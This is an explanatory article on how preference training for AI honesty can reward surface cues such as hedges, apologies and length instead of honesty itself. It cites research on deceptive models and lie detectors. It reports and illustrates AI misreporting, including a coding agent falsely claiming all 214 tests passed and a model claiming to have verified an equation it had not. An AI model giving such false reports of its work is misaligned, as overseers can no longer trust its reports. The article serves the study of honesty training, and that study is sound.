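# Surface cues that let preference-trained language models sound honest without being honest

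## How are models trained on pairs of honest and deceptive answers?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and many skills this way, but no settled way of dealing with a user. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which works by comparison. In this preference training, they collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark one answer in each pair as better, and shift the model toward answers like it.

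Developers can use the same method to train a model not to lie. They pair an honest answer with a deceptive one, mark the honest one as better, and do this thousands of times. But two answers rarely differ in honesty alone. If the honest answers are also longer, contain more apologies or use "I think" more often, training on the pairs rewards that style as much as it rewards honesty. A model that learns only the style will sound honest but may still deceive.

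### From pairs to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or by another language model acting as judge. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in scientific prose, examined four large public collections of such pairs. The biggest, the Tülu 3 mixture, holds 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Each pair gets a single mark based on all four qualities.

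A mark tells a developer which of two answers won. Training needs something more general, a way to grade an answer that nobody has compared with anything. That is the job of a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the pairs:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

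Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points below.

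The finished reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins partly to economics and philosophy, but the assumptions it takes from economics are shaky. Fitting a single score makes sense if preferences obey certain axioms, and according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of them hold for the preferences that RLHF uses. Raters change their minds, the framing of a question sways them, and their preferences have many dimensions, "squashed into one number". The last problem matters most for honesty, because an answer's honesty, length and tone all affect the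 same score, and there is no way to tell from the score how much each contributed.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal of the reinforcement learning step, high reward with little drift, and worked out which language model would achieve it best for any given reward. The answer is a model that takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward in terms of the model:

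$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, though, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which training averages over all the pairs:

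$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $s(y)$ is the score that the model in training implicitly gives to answer $y$. It is positive if training has made the answer likelier than it was at the start, and negative if training has made it less likely.
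- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, as before.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. A larger $\beta$ allows less drift.
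- $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both scores equal 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 10 while that of the rejected answer has fallen by 10. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is now 2, the loss has dropped to 0.13, and the pair's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

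The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an update affects the whole text of the chosen answer, both the "I'm sorry" and the admission that follows it. Neither loss has a term for honesty, so honesty affects training only through someone's decision about which answer to label $y_w$.

Researchers use DPO for this purpose. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes agents trained with honesty-directed DPO. One model's deception rate was 21% before training and 17% after, but the uncertainty interval for the change ran from a 20-point fall to a 12-point rise, so this training does not always produce a clear gain in honesty.

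### What counts as honest

A model might answer that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933, which is when construction began. The bridge opened in 1937. If the model gives 1933 however the question is worded, it believes that date, so its answer is inaccurate but honest.

Suppose a model answers 1937 whenever someone simply asks. A souvenir company instructs it to write a brochure and mentions that the mugs already have 1933 printed on them. If the model writes 1933, the brochure is dishonest even though the model's knowledge is accurate.

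Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes or knows, whereas accuracy is agreement with the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make the receiver accept it as true. A model's belief is defined as what it answers when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. An agent that believes its tests failed but reports a pass is lying, even if the failure was a glitch and the code was fine.

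It is harder to show that an answer is deceptive than that it is false, because a deceptive answer must contradict what the model believes. The LessWrong post *Did you lie* gives the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. The post surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most of them it found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Training data can have the same problem. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026) points out that training a model on a falsehood it does not recognize as false may only teach it a wrong fact.

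One way around the problem is to put the truth in the prompt. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) does this with a dataset called DolusChat. Each of its 65,000 examples contains several pieces of background for the assistant, a user's query, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background directly contradicts it. If the background mentions a data breach, for example, the model has that fact in its prompt. This is a reasonable proxy for knowing the fact, but it doesn't measure what the model believes. Other models, including GPT-4o, wrote the answers.

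### Why build the pairs on purpose

DolusChat consists of contrast pairs, which are preference pairs constructed so that one answer is honest and the other deceptive. The alternative would be to collect deceptive answers that a model gives without being instructed to deceive.

Deceptive answers are rare in ordinary chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, reports misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic in cases per 100,000, and finding those cases requires another model to read the reasoning behind each answer. One example found this way comes from OpenAI's internal traffic, where a model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. The script had only assigned the expected value.

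Coding agents, which carry out programming tasks and then report on them, seem to be a much richer source of deceptive answers, but their reports would need work before they could be used as training pairs. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or failed to support it, so an agent can make one through carelessness, without intending to deceive. Labelling also required one person to check each report against the record of the work and another to verify the result. To make a preference pair, somebody would still have to write the honest report that the agent should have given.

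*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found it difficult to get deceptive answers from models without training or prompting them to deceive. Two answers to the same prompt are also often too similar to rank reliably, so *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gave the model two opposite prompts and labeled each answer according to its prompt. Building pairs deliberately gives the developer both answers at once, with labels set by the design, but doesn't give the same control over what else differs between the answers.

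### One pair in full

A coding agent has changed a payment system and run its tests. Of 214 tests, two failed, and the agent has read the output. The user asks, "Did the test suite pass?" The chosen answer is honest:

> No, not completely. I ran the full suite after the change, and 212 of the 214 tests passed, but two in the payments module failed. I think the failures may come from the way I changed refund rounding, but I haven't confirmed that, and they may have been there before I started. I'm sorry I didn't check first. The full log is in test-output.txt. I'd probably hold off on merging until someone has looked at it.

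The rejected answer is deceptive:

> Yes, all 214 tests passed. The change is ready to merge.

The two differ in at least thirteen ways.

| Feature | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what the agent knows | Reports the failures it saw | Reports a pass it knows did not happen |
| Verdict | No: bad news | Yes: good news |
| Length | 82 words, six sentences | 11 words, two sentences |
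| Tone | Contrite, tentative | Brisk, confident |
| Hedges (phrases that weaken a claim) | Four: "I think", "may", "it's possible", "probably" | None |
| Apologies | Two, plus "I should have checked" | None |
| Uses of "I" | Nine | None |
| Negations | Three | None |
| Contractions | Four | None |
| Detail | Passes, failures and the module | A total |
| Pointer to evidence | Names the log file | None |
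| Guess at a cause | Refund rounding | None |
| Advice | Wait | Merge |

Only the first row is about honesty. If the test suite had actually passed, the rejected answer would have been the honest one, with the same wording. To tell which answer is honest, one has to compare the text with what the agent knows.

One reward model might give three points to any answer that agrees with what the agent knows, while another gives three points to any answer that contains an apology. On this pair, both models score the chosen answer three points higher, so both assign it a 95% chance of winning and incur a loss of 0.05. Their losses would still be equal after ten thousand more pairs with the same pattern. Their scores would differ on an answer such as "Sorry for the wait, I think we're fine, all 214 tests passed", which gets zero points from the first model and three from the second, but the training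 data contain no such answer.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so any feature that goes along with the preferred option can explain the choice. If a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, a reward model can fit every comparison by colour and later favour a small red box over a large blue one. The label "chosen" is also one bit, which records that the honest answer was preferred but not which of the thirteen rows was the reason.

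A surface cue is a feature of an answer's wording or form that correlates with the honest label in the data but does not make the answer honest. In the test-suite pair, length, hedges, apologies, contractions and the mention of a log file are all surface cues. The bad news is part of the content, but it could mislead training in the same way. Pairs can be written without most of these cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a pair in which the honest answer places the city of Krasnodar in Russia and the deceptive answer places it in South Africa, with every other word the same. The dataset also includes the negated versions, so "not" appears in both honest and deceptive answers. However, it is designed to train classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and one-sentence facts are far easier to match than accounts of a day's work.

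A cue doesn't have to appear in every pair, either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one answer had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These were ordinary preference pairs with no deliberate lies, so they bear on honesty training only by analogy.

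More direct evidence suggests that the test-suite pair exaggerates a real difference in length. Among the reports that Yang, He and colleagues studied, one agent announced "All clean" based on a filtered summary line, and a later check found a formatting error. Another reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had pushed the work to the wrong place. These two cases don't establish that wrong reports are generally shorter. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured average lengths for truthful and deceptive answers that they generated for preference training. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, the deceptive answers averaged 242 tokens and the truthful ones 291, a much smaller relative gap than 11 words against 82.

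Some pairs in that dataset are as lopsided as the invented one. In one pair, about security incidents at a hotel, the truthful answer is a numbered report with recommendations, and the deceptive answer is two sentences saying that all is well. In another, about a failing advertising campaign, the deceptive answer contains stage directions, including a nervous smile and nervous laughter, and a reward model could learn to reject it because of the laughter alone.

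## How do surface cues get into the pairs?

In each pair, one answer is labeled honest based on the instruction that produced it, who wrote it, or a judge's opinion. All of these also affect how the answers are worded.

### Opposite instructions

RLCD, a method Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates one answer from a prompt that encourages a trait and another from a prompt that discourages it. It labels the first answer as preferred because of its prompt, and nobody scores the answers afterwards. Yang and colleagues used the method for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, so for honesty it only illustrates how such pairs can arise.

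They anticipated side effects, so they wanted the two prompts to look as similar as possible and the answers to differ in little besides the trait. In their harmlessness prompts, the contrast comes from a short description in parentheses, such as "harmless" in one prompt and "harmful" in the other. They advise that matching the form of the prompts is often more worthwhile than sharpening the contrast.

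Answers to similar prompts can still differ in many ways. In one example from their harmlessness data, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. The chosen answer calls this a bad idea. It has 36 words in four sentences and contains "probably", "could" and "might". The rejected answer has 19 words, contains "absolutely" and ends with an exclamation mark. This pair may not be typical, but all of those differences went into the training data under the label "more harmless".

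A little algebra shows why the label can't separate them. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the encouraging prompt and $p_-(y)$ its probability under the discouraging one. Someone who sees two answers and has to guess which came from the encouraging prompt can use Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_1 \text{ is the chosen one}) = \frac{p_+(y_1)\,p_-(y_2)}{p_+(y_1)\,p_-(y_2) + p_+(y_2)\,p_-(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

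This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, so $r$ is the score that fits the labels best. It has no separate term for the trait, so any phrase that the encouraging prompt makes more likely raises the score. Suppose "I think" appears in 30% of the answers to an honesty prompt and 10% of the answers to a deception prompt, independently of everything else in them. An answer gains $\log 3$, about 1.1 points, for containing the phrase and loses about 0.25 points for leaving it out, whether or not it is honest.

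Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, built a public dataset that can be used to test whether telling a model to be honest changes its phrasing. They collected almost 256,000 answers to about 64,000 instructions. Before each answer, they drew a principle at random and added it to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's behaviour before the user's message. One principle asked for honesty, another for helpfulness, and others for truthfulness or an explicit statement of confidence. They wrote one version of each principle by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more. Because the principles were assigned at random, a difference in wording between the honesty answers and the helpfulness answers is an effect of the instruction.

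*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026) used this to study antithesis, which sets a claim against a rejected alternative, as in "X rather than Y". The phrase "rather than" had irritated the researchers in papers on language technology, where its rate rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They suspected that honesty training contributed to the rise, because naming a stronger claim and then rejecting it is an easy way to look careful. Before running the test, they recorded a prediction that the honesty principle would make "rather than" more common.

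Contrasting phrases were slightly more common in answers written under the honesty principle than in those written under the helpfulness principle. The odds that an answer contained "rather than" were 1.15 times as high under the honesty principle. The ratio was 1.34 for "not X but Y" and 1.13 for "instead of". But "not only X but Y", which builds a claim up, was less common under the honesty principle, with a ratio of 0.68. If 10% of the helpfulness answers had contained each phrase, about 11% of the honesty answers would have contained "rather than", 13% "not X but Y" and 7% "not only X but Y". The analysis adjusted for the writing model, the source of the question and the length of the answer, so longer answers don't explain the shift.

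The exact instruction also mattered. The ratio for "rather than" was 1.08 with an instruction to be truthful and 0.85 with an instruction to state a level of confidence. Two developers who both want honest answers could therefore get different phrases on the chosen side if their instructions differ.

This is the best causal evidence available here, but it has clear limits. The answers came from 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The comparison was between honesty and helpfulness, and none of the principles asked for deception. Honesty and deception prompts might produce wording that differs more, or differs in another way.

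### Rubrics that name the words

Developers can also write down what an honest answer looks like, either for a judge or for the model that writes the answers. Cui and colleagues did this for a judge, GPT-4. They wrote that honest models should "know what they (don't) know and express uncertainty towards the given problem". GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on honesty and three other qualities, with a written standard for each score. It read all four answers to an instruction together and explained its scores.

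That definition already includes expressing uncertainty. For honesty, Cui and colleagues used questions with reference answers, so that GPT-4 could compare the uncertainty in an answer with its accuracy. This should penalize hedging on a fact the model gets right, but GPT-4 can only assess uncertainty that the answer puts into words.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first produces one answer, then decides whether the second should be better or worse. It has the model write the second answer to match, using a list of qualities to improve or damage. For UltraFeedback's questions, the entry on honesty includes specific hedges to use: "Use weakeners such as 'I guess', 'I suppose', 'probably', and 'perhaps'".

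The entry also calls for confidence about what the model knows well, so it doesn't require hedges everywhere. The prompts that Shen and colleagues wrote to reproduce RLCD for comparison lack this balance. Their prompt for good answers contains the list of weakeners. Their prompt for bad answers, which become the rejected ones, describes a model that is over-confident, not modest and unwilling to express uncertainty. It doesn't ask for answers that hedge too much.

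The same prompts also introduce a more mechanical cue, since good answers should end with a confidence percentage and omitting it is a listed fault of bad answers. A reward model could pick out some of the chosen answers by looking for a percent sign in the last line.

Rubrics also affect length. Shen and colleagues compared the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the chosen answer was usually longer in both RMBoost and their version of RLCD. This follows from the prompts, which required a good answer to contain everything the reader needed but let a bad one leave out part of the answer or its background. Completeness is a virtue, but a dishonest answer can be just as long as an honest one.

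An automatic check on the finished pairs doesn't solve this. Shen and colleagues had a language model compare the two answers again and threw out the pairs in which it disagreed with the intended order. This removed about a quarter of the RMBoost pairs and less than 5% of the RLCD pairs. The check can remove a pair whose "worse" answer isn't worse, but it keeps a pair in which the better answer also has four more hedges.

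### Different writers

Another shortcut is to have a strong model write one answer in each pair and a weak model write the other. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier method, ALMoST, which assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, for example GPT-4's over that of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The label therefore shows only which model wrote each answer, so every habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label, and these habits can be very strong.

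When different models write the honest and deceptive answers, their writing habits can become strong surface cues. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* gave several models the titles and abstracts of the same 200 papers from 2019 and asked for full papers of about 6,400 words. GPT-4o wrote 1,473 words on average, and GPT-5.6-sol wrote 8,453. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per thousand words, and GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times, about 25 times as often, though nobody had asked for the phrase. If GPT-6-sol wrote the honest answers for a dataset and GPT-4o wrote the deceptive ones, "rather than" would predict honesty very well in that dataset but would be useless everywhere else.

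Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by drawing four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each instruction. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that one family's style would appear in both good and poor answers. This should weaken the link between style and label, but it can't remove the link entirely. GPT-4's answers are presumably still preferred in most comparisons with a small model like Alpaca-7B, so its style still appears more often in the preferred answers.

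Honesty data are especially prone to this problem when the lies are real. For example, if the dishonest responses are false reports from coding agents, and a person or a different model writes the honest ones, the two responses in every pair have different authors.

### Judges with tastes

When a judge picks the winner, surface cues can get into the pairs through the judge's own preferences about style. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour certain lengths and styles. They also had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. With so many close comparisons, a slight preference for a phrase could change quite a few labels.

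The antithesis study looked for such preferences in four public collections of preference pairs. It tested whether answers containing a given phrase were more likely to win than answers without it, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio above 1 means they were. The highest ratio for "rather than" was 1.37, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58%.

| Phrase | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) |
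|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| instead of | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| not X but Y | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| not only X but Y | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |

People favored answers with "rather than" more than the AI judges did. The table shows only a correlation, though. Those answers may also explain things better, and the analysis could not adjust for that.

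In the row for "not X but Y", the honesty instruction made the phrase more common, but answers containing it lost more often than they won with both AI judges. A developer who labels by instruction would therefore tend to find the phrase on the chosen side, while one who asks GPT-4o to pick the better answer would tend to find it on the rejected side.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one text that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. They took 424 sentences with a "rather than" clause from real papers and deleted the clause. Four open reward models scored both versions as the next sentence of the paper. Because deleting a clause also shortens the sentence, the researchers added a third version that replaced the clause with one of the same length but without any contrast. The numbers below are average differences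 in score.

| Reward model | "Rather than" clause over no clause | Neutral clause over no clause | "Rather than" clause over neutral clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The neutral clause produced between 54% and 70% of the original's gain, so more than half of the gain came from having any clause at all. The remaining difference is still considerable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.13 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.26 points to 56%. The difference remained after an adjustment for how positive each version sounded.

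These results don't establish that the models reward antithesis as such, because each sentence had only one neutral replacement, and the original clause may have said something more useful. The four models also belong to one family, Skywork-Reward-V2, and only two of them clearly preferred the original to the neutral version when the sentences came from 2019 papers. Still, three of the four gave extra credit to the clauses that one of the study's two main human readers had marked as annoying. A judge who compares two single answers doesn't see a phrase repeated often enough to find it tiresome.

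There is also evidence against the idea that training on such preferences spreads the phrase. GPT-4o's choices in the Tülu 3 preference data slightly favoured "rather than", but preference training did not make the phrase more common. The researchers had three released versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write papers: one trained on example answers, one further trained with DPO, and the final version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checkable tasks. For papers based on 2026 titles, the rate of "rather than" was 0.44 per thousand words after the first stage, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 at the end. For 2019 titles, it was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04.

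Each version wrote only one short paper per title, so the rates for the 2026 titles are based on a few dozen uses in all. The researchers think the habit comes from the preference data and objectives of commercial models, and they say that testing this would require a model that has both the habit and a known training history. Until someone runs that test, the Tülu result counts against their explanation. A cue this weak can apparently be present in 270,000 pairs without becoming a visible habit of the model trained on them.

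### How DolusChat's two sides were written

DolusChat, the 65,000-example dataset from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, avoids some of these problems. For each pair, a single model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash) writes both the truthful and the deceptive answer in response to one prompt. Because the prompt calls for one answer of each kind, no judge chooses the honest one afterwards.

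Each example starts from an outline. One outline specifies a robot coach at an arts academy, a junior user and a lie by omission to avoid punishment. The writing model invents a sensitive fact that the assistant has a reason to hide (in this case, that the coach taught a dancer outdated choreography), adds up to ten harmless facts, and writes a question from the user. It then writes a truthful answer, which must reveal the sensitive fact, and a deceptive answer, which must omit, fabricate, exaggerate or minimize, as the outline requires.

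The prompt calls for harmless facts about as long and detailed as the sensitive one, but it sets no such requirement for the answers. They only have to be plausible and fit the context and the intended difficulty, and a careful reader with the full background must be able to recognize the deceptive one.

Truthful answers in this design will usually contain more bad news than deceptive ones, because they always reveal something the assistant has an incentive to hide. The writing model's prompt contains five worked examples, and in four of them the truthful answer reports a mistake, a missed requirement or a crime. Three of the truthful answers begin with "Yes" and none of the deceptive ones do. Length shows no such pattern, since the deceptive answer is longer in three of the five.

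Three sample pairs from the finished dataset suggest a difference in tone between truthful and deceptive answers. The truthful answers contain "I'm afraid", "I must inform you" and "To be fully transparent", while one of the deceptive answers is "thrilled to report" that a failing project is making "groundbreaking progress". But in a pair about a designer's banner ads, the deceptive answer contains the hedges "I think", "I suspect" and "I believe", and the truthful answer has none of them. The lie is also the more heavily hedged answer in a pair about a death in a hotel. A handful of samples can't establish a pattern across 65,000 pairs, but these show that the honest answer doesn't always sound more tentative.

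Cundy and Gleave do not report comparing the two sides for length, hedging or vocabulary. Their prompt has the writing model review its plan for the scenario and the lie, but not the style of the answers. Cundy and Gleave did notice some differences in wording. When they wrote a false answer by hand to imitate the truthful ones, they filled it with words such as "unfortunately", which they describe as common in truthful answers. They give no counts, but the dataset is public, so anyone can count the words.

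## Why does preference training pick up a cue along with honesty, or instead of it?

Models don't learn every cue in the preference pairs. In Tülu 3, for example, the phrase "rather than" was not picked up. But models learn some cues almost entirely in place of honesty. The outcome depends largely on how often the cue fails and how well the model could already recognize honesty. A model with only two features can illustrate why.

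### One step of training

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by how honest it is and how much it hedges:

$$r(y) = w_h\,h(y) + w_c\,c(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the honesty that the model detects in answer $y$, $c(y)$ is the amount of hedging, and $w_h$ and $w_c$ are weights that start at zero. Training adjusts only the weights. Only differences within a pair affect the loss, so let $\Delta h$ and $\Delta c$ be the chosen answer's honesty and hedging minus the rejected answer's. The chosen answer leads by $m = w_h\,\Delta h + w_c\,\Delta c$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, as before. DPO's loss has the same form, with $\beta$ multiplying the lead.

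To reduce the loss on a pair, training moves each weight in proportion to

$$(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta h \quad\text{for honesty,}\qquad (1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta c \quad\text{for hedging.}$$

When both weights are zero, every lead is 0 and $1-\sigma(0)$ is one half. A first step of size 1, averaged over all pairs, therefore sets each weight to half the average difference in its feature. The formula is the same for both features, so the step does not depend on whether a feature makes an answer honest or is merely correlated with honesty.

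In a numerical example, the honest answer wins every pair. The model represents honesty weakly, so the honesty difference is only 0.5 in each pair. Hedging is easy to detect, so the hedging difference is +1 in the 90% of pairs where the honest answer is more hedged and −1 in the 10% where it is less hedged, for an average of 0.8. After one training step, the weight is 0.25 for honesty and 0.4 for hedging.

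In a typical pair, the honest answer leads by $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.525$, which gives it a 63% chance of being preferred. In a cue-reversed pair, where the deceptive answer has the hedges, the honest answer's lead is $0.125 - 0.4 = -0.275$, so the model scores the deceptive answer higher even though every label in the data favoured the honest one.

Weak representation lowers the honesty score in two ways, because a smaller honesty difference reduces both the honesty weight and the score for any given weight. If the honesty difference were 1, like the hedging difference, the honesty weight would be 0.5, and the honest answer would score 0.1 higher even in the cue-reversed pair.

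Research on the related case of truth gives some support to the assumption that a model represents honesty weakly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contained claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to judge surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the model switched back and forth between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true, and more training did not steadily improve its ability to tell the truths from the misconceptions. Recognizing a lie is presumably no easier, whereas a hedge is visible in the text.

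### More steps

All the labels in this example are correct, and one pair in ten contradicts the cue. With enough training, those pairs correct the ranking. The table continues the calculation with more steps of size 1.

| Steps | Honesty weight | Hedging weight | Lead in a typical pair | Lead in a cue-reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 2.11 | −0.76 |
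| 21 | 2.14 | 1.55 | 2.62 | −0.49 |
| 37 | 3.00 | 1.48 | 2.98 | 0.02 |

After ten steps, the model prefers the hedged lie by a wider margin than it did after one. By then it ranks the typical pairs correctly with some confidence, so each exception affects the next update about six times as much as a typical pair. But there are nine typical pairs for every exception, so the hedging weight keeps growing. It peaks at around step 21 and then shrinks. At around step 37, the model starts to prefer the honest answer in cue-reversed pairs. If training continued forever, the honesty weight would grow without limit and the hedging weight would settle near 1.1.

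The cue also slows the learning of honesty. If the answers had differed only in honesty, the honesty weight would have reached 1.92 after ten steps, compared with 1.35 here. Once hedging is enough to rank most pairs correctly, those pairs change every weight less, including the one for honesty.

If the honest answer is always the more hedged one, with no exceptions, the lead on a cue-reversed pair never recovers. Each step adds twice as much to the hedging weight as to the honesty weight. After ten steps the weights are 2.0 and 1.0, the lead is −1.5, and further training only lowers it. The test-suite pair would have this effect if every other pair followed the same pattern.

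The example also assumed that the model can detect some honesty difference in every pair. Suppose the difference is 1 in half of the pairs and 0 in the other half, where the lie is too subtle for the model to notice. The average is still 0.5, so the first step is the same. But in the pairs with subtle lies, hedging is the only thing that predicts the label, and it is right nine times out of ten. The hedging weight that fits those pairs best is $\log 9$, about 2.2, which gives the more hedged answer a 90% chance of winning.

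Neither more training nor more pairs of the same kind can push the weight below that level, because a weight of 2.2 best predicts these labels. This weight becomes a problem when a subtle lie contains plenty of hedges. A larger honesty weight doesn't help in that case, because it multiplies a difference of zero.

### The general result

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues worked out the theory for DPO with any number of features in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). They divide the features into causal ones, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious ones, which correlate with the training labels but don't affect quality. For contrast pairs, honesty would be a causal feature and hedging a spurious one.

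Their result rests on several assumptions. Changing only the spurious features of an answer must not change which answer people prefer. The model's score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, so that training can change the weights but not the features themselves. And the leads must stay small, well below 1, so that a straight line can stand in for the logistic curve. Training then settles where

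$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

In this equation, $\tilde\theta$ lists the changes in the weights since the start of training, and $\mu$ lists the average differences between chosen and rejected answers. For every two features, the table $\Sigma$ gives the average product of their differences.

Solving the equation for the spurious weights gives two terms. The first, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, appears when the chosen answers have more of the cue on average, as in the hedging example. The second, causal-spurious leakage, appears when the difference in the cue is related to the difference in quality. Their theorem shows that if either condition holds, the weights on spurious features are "generically" nonzero, meaning in all but a vanishingly small set of cases.

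The example with subtle lies fits the theorem. With $\beta$ set to 1, the equation gives honesty a weight of 1.06 and hedging a weight of 1.18. The hedging weight is well below 2.2 because a straight line approximates the logistic curve poorly at this size, but both calculations give hedging a large weight. The first example is one of the rare exceptions. Its honesty difference never varies, and the equation gives hedging a weight of exactly 0.

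Leakage is less obvious, and it can teach the model to penalize a cue that is equally common in honest and deceptive answers. Suppose half of the lies are blatant, with an honesty difference of 1, and in those pairs the honest answer is more hedged. The other half are too subtle for the model to notice, and in those pairs the honest answer is less hedged by the same amount. Honest and deceptive answers then contain the same amount of hedging on average, so a developer who compared the averages would find nothing wrong. But the equation gives a weight of 4 for honesty and −2 for hedging. The model learns to penalize hedging because, in the pairs with subtle lies, less hedging is the only sign of which answer won.

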